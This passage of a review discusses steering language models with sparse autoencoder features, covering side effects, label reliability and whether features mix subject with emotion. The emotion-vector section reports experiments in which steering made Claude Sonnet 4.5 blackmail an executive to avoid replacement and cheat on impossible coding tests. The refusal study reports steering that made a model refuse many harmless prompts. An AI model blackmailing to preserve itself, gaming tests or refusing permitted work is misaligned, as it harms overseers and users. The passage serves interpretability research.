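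Among these studies, this result most clearly supports the explanation that later layers shape the effect, because the change at layer 12 has the same direction in every context. It agrees with the low stability scores, mostly around 0.2, that Duan found for the same model. If steering an illness feature produces distress in a handful of texts, that distress may depend on the prompts used, and other prompts may produce none.

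As with Duan's scores, however, the consistency of a feature's effect does not show whether the feature is clean or bundled.

The study covers only one layer of one small model, and its selection of value-like features is questionable. For the ReLU SAE, 12,900 features passed the test, about a fifth of the dictionary. Many of them probably have little to do with countries, and including them could make value-like features look less consistent than they are.

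### Refusal features and lost accuracy

Some unexpected effects of steering are simply damage to the model. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found this in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, when they tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini safer. They started with a single refusal, in which the model had been asked how to make a Molotov cocktail. They tested the features active in that reply and chose the one that most reliably increased refusals, feature 22373 at layer 6. The table shows the results of clamping this feature at 10 and 12, and of instead instructing the model to consider safety. The refusal rates are for Wild Guard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts.

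| | No steering | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The steered model's scores fell even in harmless subjects such as mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusals did not cause the drop. On MMLU, which offers four choices per question, the model picked answer C much more often than any other.

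The researchers repeated the test with a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety. Steering it could reduce accuracy even more than steering refusal, and the model's output included the false claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This suggests that the steering was too strong, since two features with very different labels similarly reduced accuracy. But the study lacks the obvious control, steering with a random direction of the same size, so the researchers can't rule out that both features contain something the model needs for many tasks. A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar loss, with accuracy in mathematics falling from 78.9 to 60.7 percent.

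Clamping the feature may increase refusals of harmless prompts because the model already confuses harmless questions with harmful ones that use similar words. On another set of prompts, which includes questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", the written instruction increased refusals of harmless prompts from 21.6 to 55.2 percent, and clamping the feature at 12 increased them to 45.6 percent. At least part of this side effect can therefore be explained without assuming that the SAE merged two concepts.

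### Side effects without an SAE

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured side effects for five steering methods that do not use SAEs. Most of these compute a direction from contrasting examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to answer harmful requests, make fewer things up, or show less bias. They then tested each steered model on everything else, 17 datasets in all. If $y_i$ is the score on dataset $i$ before steering and $y_i'$ the score afterwards, their measure of side effects over the $n$ untargeted datasets is

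$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i (y_i' - y_i)^2}.$$

Squaring the changes keeps gains on one dataset from canceling losses on another.

Steering a model to answer harmful requests also made it more likely to flatter users and prolong conversations. Steering against one kind of made-up answer moved Gemma's answers on political topics to the left and Llama's to the right. None of these steering directions came from an SAE, so an SAE can't have merged the concepts. The model may blend them, later layers may connect them, or the example texts used to find the directions may have differed in more than the intended way. For instance, if all the harmful examples were also rude, the direction would include rudeness.

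Reasoning scores hardly changed, with side effects below 2 percent, whereas Phi-3 Mini had large losses. This comparison of the two kinds of steering is unfair because Siu and colleagues screened their directions for how much they disturbed the model on ordinary instructions, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately included a strength that maximized refusals.

### Well-labelled SAEs are only slightly better for steering

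If labels described effects well, SAEs with better labels should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE had about 16,000 features, and the researchers sampled 100 of them for the comparison.

For interpretability, they used SAEBench's yes-or-no label score. For steering, they used the scoring method of AxBench. A judge model gives each steered text a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and being fluent ($F$). The final score is

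$$\frac{3}{\frac1C + \frac1I + \frac1F}.$$

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero.

Across the 90 SAEs, the two rankings had a Kendall's $\tau_b$ of about 0.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that, ignoring ties, the SAE with better labels also steers better in about 65 percent of pairs. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, where $\tau_b$ reached 0.54, and was near zero or slightly negative in the least sparse ones, though each of these groups contained only 15 SAEs.

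The comparison is consistent with several explanations. For example, a label can describe a feature's encoder well but its decoder badly, or later layers can turn an accurately labelled direction into something else. The comparison also provides little evidence about off-target effects, because a text about illness that follows the instruction and reads fluently gets the top score even if steering has made its tone distressed. A bundled feature can therefore have an excellent steering score. Because the study ranks whole SAEs, it does not show how closely the two scores match for individual features.

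### What the SAE itself contributes

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods steered models better than SAEs did. Later work showed that this was partly due to the choice of SAE features. When Arad and colleagues filtered features by output score on Gemma 2 9B, the gap between SAE steering and prompting shrank by about a third at layer 20 and about an eighth at layer 31.

Wang and colleagues propose a different filter, which measures how much strengthening a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token. They average the log probabilities of the $k$ likeliest tokens and reverse the sign,

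$$C_k = -\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j,$$

once with the feature strengthened and once without, and select features for which $C_k$ changes most in either direction. They report steering scores 52.5 percent higher on average than with Arad and colleagues' method. Among the selected features, the relationship between interpretability and steering disappeared, with a $\tau_b$ near zero.

Better selection therefore answers part of the criticism from AxBench, but it doesn't make labels more reliable. The confidence filter doesn't use the label, so it would select a feature that added both illness and distress as readily as one that added only illness, if the two features changed the model's confidence by the same amount.

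Korznikov and colleagues (2026), cited by Hoang and colleagues, froze the encoders and decoders of SAEs at random values. These SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones at editing the model's behavior and at detecting known concepts from a few features. Success on such tests is therefore weak evidence that a feature's direction matches a concept in the model.

Selecting features after seeing how they perform could explain part of this result. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the direction for any given concept. Among 16,000 random directions, the best match should have a cosine of about 0.09, and adding up the best 100 gives a direction with a cosine of about 0.5. Selecting many features this way may therefore produce a useful direction even if the features are random.

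Choosing a feature in advance is a harder test. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, random directions of the same size rarely reproduced the effects of the chosen features. In Gemma, strengthening three features together broke 58.3 percent of the answers to ordinary requests such as recipes, compared with 1.7 percent for random directions. In Llama, suppressing features broke between 12.5 and 20.8 percent, and random directions broke none. The trained directions clearly affect the model differently from random ones, but this comparison can't show whether each direction contains one concept or several.

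## Evidence that one feature can carry both content and affect

To show that one feature carries both a subject and a tone, a researcher has to vary the two separately. A two-by-two test does this with four kinds of matched text, such as distressed and calm passages about illness and about moving house.

### Crossing subject with tone

Suppose a feature has these average activations on the four kinds of text. The numbers are invented.

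| | Distressed | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | 8 | 3 |
| Moving house | 2 | 0 |

The content effect is the average change when the subject becomes illness and the tone stays the same:

$$\frac{(8-2)+(3-0)}{2} = 4.5.$$

The affect effect is the average change when the tone becomes distressed and the subject stays the same:

$$\frac{(8-3)+(2-0)}{2} = 3.5.$$

The interaction is the extra amount that distress adds when the subject is illness, $(8-3)-(2-0) = 3$. The label "illness" would explain the effect of content but not the effect of distress, which is nearly as large.

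An ordinary encoder can produce the same four numbers without the feature representing the combination "distress about illness". If illness adds 6 to the feature's score, distress adds 5 and the offset is −3, the scores are 8 with both, 3 with illness alone, 2 with distress alone and −3 with neither. The ReLU turns the −3 into 0, which creates the whole interaction. An interaction in the activations is therefore poor evidence for a separate code of the kind Claflin proposed.

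Matching the texts is hard because calm accounts of illness are often clinical notes, while distressed ones are often told by the patient. A feature for first-person narration would then activate more strongly on the distressed accounts and appear to carry affect when it doesn't. The four passages in a set should therefore share a narrator, a length and a style, and the researcher needs many such sets on several subjects.

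Comparing matched texts tests only the encoder, even when the match is perfect. The next table shows the results of this test for features from the earlier two-concept model, where $c$ is illness and $a$ is distress.

| Feature | Both | Illness only | Distress only | Content effect | Affect effect | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean illness feature | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $c$ |
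| Hedged feature | 1.38 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.53 | $0.85c + 0.53a$ |
| Absorbing feature | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | $(c+a)/\sqrt2$ |
| Illness feature after absorption | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | $c$ |

Judged by its activations, the absorbing feature looks like a pure distress feature, but its decoder adds illness and distress equally. The remaining illness feature activates less when distress is present, although its decoder adds only illness. Activations alone would therefore give a wrong account of what each feature adds.

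### Removing the affect from a direction

The other half of the test changes what the feature writes. If $a$ is a direction of length one for distress, subtracting the feature's component along it gives

$$d' = d - (d \cdot a)\,a.$$

The researcher rescales $d'$ to the length of $d$, steers the same prompts with each vector at the same coefficient, and has the topic and tone of the outputs rated separately. For the hedged feature, the subtraction leaves $0.85c$, and rescaling gives $c$. At a coefficient of 10, $d'$ adds 10 units of illness and no distress, while $d$ adds 8.5 units of illness and 5.3 of distress. If the text steered with $d'$ is still about illness but calm, the distress came from the component along $a$, whether that component came from the SAE or the model itself.

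Without rescaling, $d'$ would steer the model less strongly, and that alone might make the text calmer. Subtracting an equally large component along a random direction is a useful control, since it should leave the tone unchanged.

This test depends on a good estimate of $a$. Suppose the researcher estimates it by subtracting activations on calm passages about moving house from activations on distressed passages about illness. The estimate then also contains illness, and points along $(c+a)/\sqrt2$. Removing it from a clean illness feature, $d = c$, leaves $0.5c - 0.5a$, or $d' = 0.71c - 0.71a$ after rescaling. Steering with $d'$ suppresses distress. If illness text tends to be somewhat distressed, the output will be calmer than with $d$, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the clean feature contained distress. The hedged feature gives the same $d'$, so the researcher can't use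 this test to tell the two features apart.

With a noisy estimate, researchers could make the opposite mistake and blame later layers for distress that the subtraction left behind. If the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the true one and the rest is unrelated noise, the subtraction removes only $0.7^2$, or 49 percent, of the distress, so the text may stay distressed.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

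A good estimate of an affect direction requires texts that cover the same topics for every emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built such a set for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, about 205,000 stories in all. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories from the 50th token onwards, then subtracted the average across emotions. Because every emotion had the same topics, the subtraction should remove most of the topic content.

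To remove some of the remaining unrelated content from the emotion vectors, they ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main axes along which its activations varied, and projected out enough of those axes to account for half of the variance. This is the same operation as $d'$. Their main findings also held without this step.

These vectors are averages of activations, not SAE features. They show that affect has its own directions, which a feature's decoder could contain, but not that any SAE feature is bundled.

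The directions are arranged much as psychologists would expect. Fear lies close to anxiety and sadness close to grief, while joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity. The largest axis of variation accounts for 26 percent of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The second-largest accounts for 15 percent and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Both correlations cover the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study.

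This arrangement complicates the projection test because removing one "distress" direction removes only part of fear and grief, so a researcher may need to remove several directions at once. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the model represents the current speaker's emotion along directions nearly perpendicular to those for the other person's emotion. An $a$ computed from distressed narrators could therefore miss the distress of someone the narrator is talking to.

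The researchers also varied the emotion of a prompt while keeping its words almost constant. In one pair, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Early layers showed no systematic difference, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose. In another pair, a user describes a marriage that has been going either well or badly, and both prompts end with the same sentence about an anniversary party. In late layers, the "happy" vector still differed on that shared sentence. So the model can represent affect somewhat independently of the words in front of it, though content is not quite fixed, because an overdose is also a different situation from a safe dose.

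The vectors do not perfectly separate content from affect either. One of the words that the "desperate" vector promotes most is "bankrupt", which describes a circumstance rather than a feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues expect some quirks of their stories to remain in the vectors.

Small amounts of steering along these vectors had large effects. In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant that is about to be replaced, and it learns that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The table shows how often an early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail. Steering strengths are fractions of the residual stream's average norm.

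| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" at +0.05 | 72% |
| "Desperate" at −0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm" at +0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm" at −0.05 | 66% |

Steering with "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate, so whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant doesn't by itself explain the result. In another test, the model had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. Raising the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the share of attempts in which the model cheated from about 5 to about 70 percent. Raising the strength of "calm" lowered that share from about 65 to about 10 percent.

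In one of the coding transcripts, steering with "desperate" led the model to cheat, although its writing showed no sign of desperation. A researcher who compares $d$ with $d'$ only by the tone of the text could miss such an effect, so the comparison should also include what the model does.

These numbers also suggest that a feature would need to contain only a little affect for it to matter in steering. Louapre's best steering strength for the Eiffel Tower was about half the length of the stream. At that strength, a feature with a cosine of 0.1 with "desperate" would add 0.05 of the stream's length along the "desperate" direction, as much as in the blackmail test. This is a rough comparison between different models, and 0.05 may not have the same effect in Llama, but it fits the absorption study's finding that a second concept can matter at a cosine of 0.12.

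### First-person features that also produce emotion

In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) looked for affect in SAE features. They steered the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B about halfway through each model, using SAEs with about 131,000 features. Five other language models then judged which emotion each generated scene expressed. The emotions came from a list of 27 by the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner.

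Presa and de Oliveira catalogued eleven features in each model for ways of speaking in the first person. One Llama feature produces the standard self-description of an AI assistant. Another produces a lyrical voice, and a third produces an autobiographical voice with memories of postwar Detroit and a General Motors assembly line. When they used such features to steer scenes, some also produced a specific emotion.

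| Model | First-person voice | Emotion in the scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Autobiographical, Midwestern | Adoration |
| Llama | Lyrical chronicler | Empathic pain |
| Llama | AI assistant | Disgust |
| Gemma | AI assistant | Fear |
| Gemma | Mixes in words from other languages | Disgust |

In both models, the assistant feature strengthened the assistant's voice and produced the emotion at the same steering coefficient, so a larger coefficient doesn't explain the emotion.

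Of these features, the Detroit feature comes closest to carrying both content and affect. It has a recognizable subject, and no one would expect adoration from a label like "autobiographical, Midwestern." But the voice and the emotion appeared on different prompts, and Presa and de Oliveira did not check how the feature's activation depends on subject and tone, or steer with an adoration direction removed. The decoder may contain adoration, or it may contain only a way of reminiscing that later layers turn into a tender scene when the model is prompted for one.

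They had expected features for voices and features for emotions to be two distinct kinds, but they now conclude that the distinction is a tendency with exceptions.

Llama also has a feature whose effect depends on the prompt. When the model writes a scene, steering with this feature makes the prose more concrete and physical, as in the advice to "show, don't tell". When the model is asked about its inner life, steering at the same strength produces lines such as "my body is a story being read". This again suggests that one direction can have several effects, depending on what later layers do with it.

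### Features that write an emotion and features that write its setting

Presa and de Oliveira also looked for features that name an emotion, meaning that the decoder direction promotes words for that emotion. Llama's embarrassment feature is a clear case, with "embarrassment", "shame" and "humiliation" among its top tokens. Other features produced their emotion just as reliably without promoting any word for it, so checking their top tokens for emotion words would have missed them. The awe feature promotes "atmospheric", "feeling" and "impact". The horror feature promotes word endings such as "-lessly" and "-fulness", yet the judges chose horror for all seven of its scenes.

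Some features that fired most distinctively on emotional scenes turned out to promote words for the setting. The top candidate for boredom promotes "wait" and "patience", and the one for excitement promotes "festival", "concert" and "camping". The candidate for confusion promotes "street", "city" and "sidewalk". Steering with it produced scenes of being lost in a city, which the judges never classed as confusion. A label based on the activating texts could easily have been "confusion", which names the affect but omits the city streets that the direction mostly adds.

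Boredom and sadness were hard to separate. An earlier boredom feature in Llama promotes "tired", "defeat" and "bleak", and the judges classed five of its seven scenes as sad. The same feature appears in the catalogue of first-person voices, where it produces a disengaged, disillusioned speaker. In Gemma, by contrast, a feature whose top words looked purely sad produced boredom at coefficients of 400 and 800, and sadness only at 1,200. Presa and de Oliveira suggest that the two companies' training suppressed different emotions, but they did not test this. I think a simpler explanation is more likely: boredom and sadness are both unpleasant and low in arousal, so their directions should overlap, and a small error in a feature's direction could switch the text from one to the other.

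Joy and adoration seemed to appear in Llama only when the researchers combined several features. No single feature they tried at first produced joy. They then added the excitement feature at a strength of 8 and a first-person feature with a reverent, grateful voice at 4.5, and all five judges chose joy for all three scenes. If the two directions are perpendicular, the combined push has a strength of about 9.2, not much more than the 8 from the excitement feature, which produced excitement when used alone. Adoration appeared with three features (romance, the reverent voice and "show, don't tell") and received 12 of 15 votes.

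However, both cases depend on how the judges were asked. When the judges had to pick one emotion from a list, some single features in Llama produced joy too, and the Detroit feature produced adoration by itself. Gemma had a single joy feature from the start. The combinations do show that a feature can help produce an emotion it doesn't produce alone. In an ordinary steering experiment, the prompt supplies the other active features, so an unexpected emotion may come from the combination even if the steered feature doesn't contain it.

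### How far to trust these results

All of these findings rest on the five judge models' ratings, and no people rated the scenes. The lists of emotions that the judges chose from had no "none of these" option, so even neutral or broken text was labeled with an emotion. Presa and de Oliveira discovered this when steering with a random feature as a control produced incoherent text, which the judges labeled as confusion in six of seven cases. They therefore recommend random controls in every test, though they used only two random features.

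The problem may affect one of their claims. In both models, a candidate feature for appreciating beauty produced confusion at some strengths, which they interpret as a sign that the two emotions are close together in the model. But in Llama this happened only at the higher strength, where the text may just have been incoherent. Similarly, Gemma's envy feature passed at a coefficient of 1,600 by producing words for envy without a coherent scene.

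One or two of the five matches in the table above could easily be due to chance, though probably not all of them. Presa and de Oliveira calculate that chance can't explain their results. If each judge picked one of 15 emotions at random, a given emotion would win at least three of five votes in about 1 scene in 370, and would almost never do so twice in a row. But the judges read the same scene, so their votes aren't independent. If they always agreed, and the emotion they agreed on were random, a feature's two scenes would get the same emotion 1 time in 15. Among eleven first-person features, about 0.7 would then appear to have an emotion of their own. The number is higher if unsteered scenes favor certain emotions or if the researchers try several strengths.

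The wording of the question also mattered. Judges answered either a strict question, whether a scene *primarily* expresses an emotion, or a soft one, whether it could plausibly evoke that emotion. On Gemma's scenes, agreement among the judges was only 0.28 with the strict question and 0.53 with the soft one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one part of the study, single features produced 12 of the 15 emotions in Llama but only three in Gemma under the strict question. Under the soft question, with a wider range of steering strengths, they produced 13 and 11. Presa and de Oliveira think that Gemma conveys emotion through imagery where Llama names it, and Llama's scenes did contain emotion words 1.89 times as often as Gemma's.

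Neither question works well for finding bundled features. The distress in a bundled illness feature may be secondary, so a judge looking for the primary emotion could miss it. Almost any scene about illness could plausibly evoke distress, so a judge answering the soft question would report it for clean features too. Rating the amount of distress, and comparing the ratings with those for unsteered scenes on the same subject, would avoid both problems.

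The Llama results are also less certain because Presa and de Oliveira applied an SAE trained on the base model to the instruction-tuned model. Steering still works, because a direction can be added to any model of the same size, but the SAE may describe the tuned model's activations less well and could lack directions that tuning introduced. Presa and de Oliveira describe the assistant feature as heavily shaped by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training that turns a base model into an assistant. But the SAE learned this direction from activations that predate RLHF, so RLHF can't have created it, though the tuned model may use it in new ways. This doubt doesn't apply to Gemma, whose SAE was trained on the instruction-tuned model.

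### The hatred feature

The self-hatred in Claude 3 Sonnet is a more dramatic example, but Templeton and colleagues describe it in only a few sentences. The model called its own output the "racist hate speech" of a "deplorable bot". The researchers add that such steering may force the model to do something it was trained to resist.

This passage favors the explanation that later layers reacted to the text. The self-criticism is about sentences the model had just written, and a direction that contained shame would not obviously produce self-criticism that alternates with slurs. The feature was also set to 20 times its maximum, twice the usual upper limit in that study, and a reaction from the rest of the model seems more likely at that strength.

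The label may also be too narrow. Templeton and colleagues left the feature's activating passages out of the main text because they are offensive. People who quote slurs online often do so to condemn them. If the passages included such posts, the feature could cover both the slur and the condemnation.

It is also possible that the self-hatred involved no second concept. Hatred needs a target, but the steered direction may add only hostility without specifying one. Later layers could then direct that hostility at an ethnic group in one sentence and at the speaker in the next.

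Another feature from Templeton and colleagues could help decide between these readings. It fires on internal conflicts and dilemmas, and clamping it in a different experiment changed the model's response from claiming to have forgotten a word to stating that it could not. If the model was reacting to its own text in the hatred experiment, this feature might become active only after the first hateful sentences. They don't report this measurement, and a single feature at a single strength is weak evidence for either reading.

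### Evidence that SAEs keep affect separate

Other results suggest that SAEs often represent affect in separate features. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, studied how Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B recognize emotions. They collected 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotion, added the words "the emotion implied is:" and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. They grouped the features into 82 topics by their public labels and had GPT-4o-mini classify each topic as syntax, concept or emotion.

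In all three models, syntax features became active in the earliest layers, followed by concept features and then emotion features. Shu and colleagues therefore argue that earlier studies that detected emotion halfway through a model were probably detecting concepts that usually accompany an emotion. Presa and de Oliveira steered at about that depth, and their features for waiting and for festivals look like such concepts.

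Shu and colleagues switched features off one at a time and measured the change in each emotion word's logit. They kept 105 influential features in Gemma 2 2B, 77 of them in the last group of layers.

| Emotion | Influential features in the last layers of Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|
| Joy | 36 |
| Anger | 31 |
| Fear | 30 |
| Sadness | 28 |
| Disgust | 19 |
| Surprise | 17 |

The counts add up to 161, so each of the 77 features influenced about two emotions on average. The average is nearly the same for the other two models. Some features strongly affected only one emotion, but many carried something that several emotions share.

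The researchers then learned a multiplier for each influential feature. In Gemma 2 2B, only 26 features changed by more than 10 percent, and the model's average F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and is at best 1) rose from 0.55 to 0.66. For disgust, it rose from 0.28 to 0.68. The models' general ability to predict text stayed about the same or fell by up to 10 percent. A small set of features can therefore change how a model judges emotion without greatly harming its text prediction, which would be difficult if affect were spread evenly across features for every subject.

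But this study could not have found bundled features even if they were common. Its categories come from labels, which often leave out the tone, and each topic had to go into exactly one category. A feature for both illness and distress would therefore count as either "concept" or "emotion". The model also had to answer the prompt with the name of an emotion, so the features active in late layers may just help to write that name. Setting the tone of a story could involve different features.

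Four of the six features whose activations the method increased most in Gemma 2 2B have labels that combine a subject with a feeling. One covers "spiritual experiences and feelings of connection". Another covers identity crises and the emotional turmoil that comes with society's expectations. Shu and colleagues treat it as their disgust feature, although its label does not mention disgust. They found no feature labeled as disgust among those that influenced this feature, and conclude that the model builds disgust from related concepts.

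Templeton and colleagues also found a feature that fires on sarcastic praise ("Your massive inellect and talent is wasted here") and another that fires on fawning praise. The two came from dictionaries of different sizes, but they suggest that an SAE can separate praise by its tone. Each feature still combines content and affect, as the earlier "blue square" feature combines color and shape. Steering with either one causes no surprise because its label mentions both parts.

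The direct evidence that SAE features bundle content with affect is thin. The strongest evidence is a handful of first-person features that also produce an emotion, but language models judged the scenes, and some of the results may be due to chance. Neither Presa and de Oliveira nor Shu and colleagues crossed subjects with tones. Claflin came closest by crossing formality with emotion, but tested only one selected feature and did not include subject as a factor. The identity-crisis feature would be a natural one to test first because its label includes both a subject and a feeling, and steering might also produce disgust, which is not in the label.
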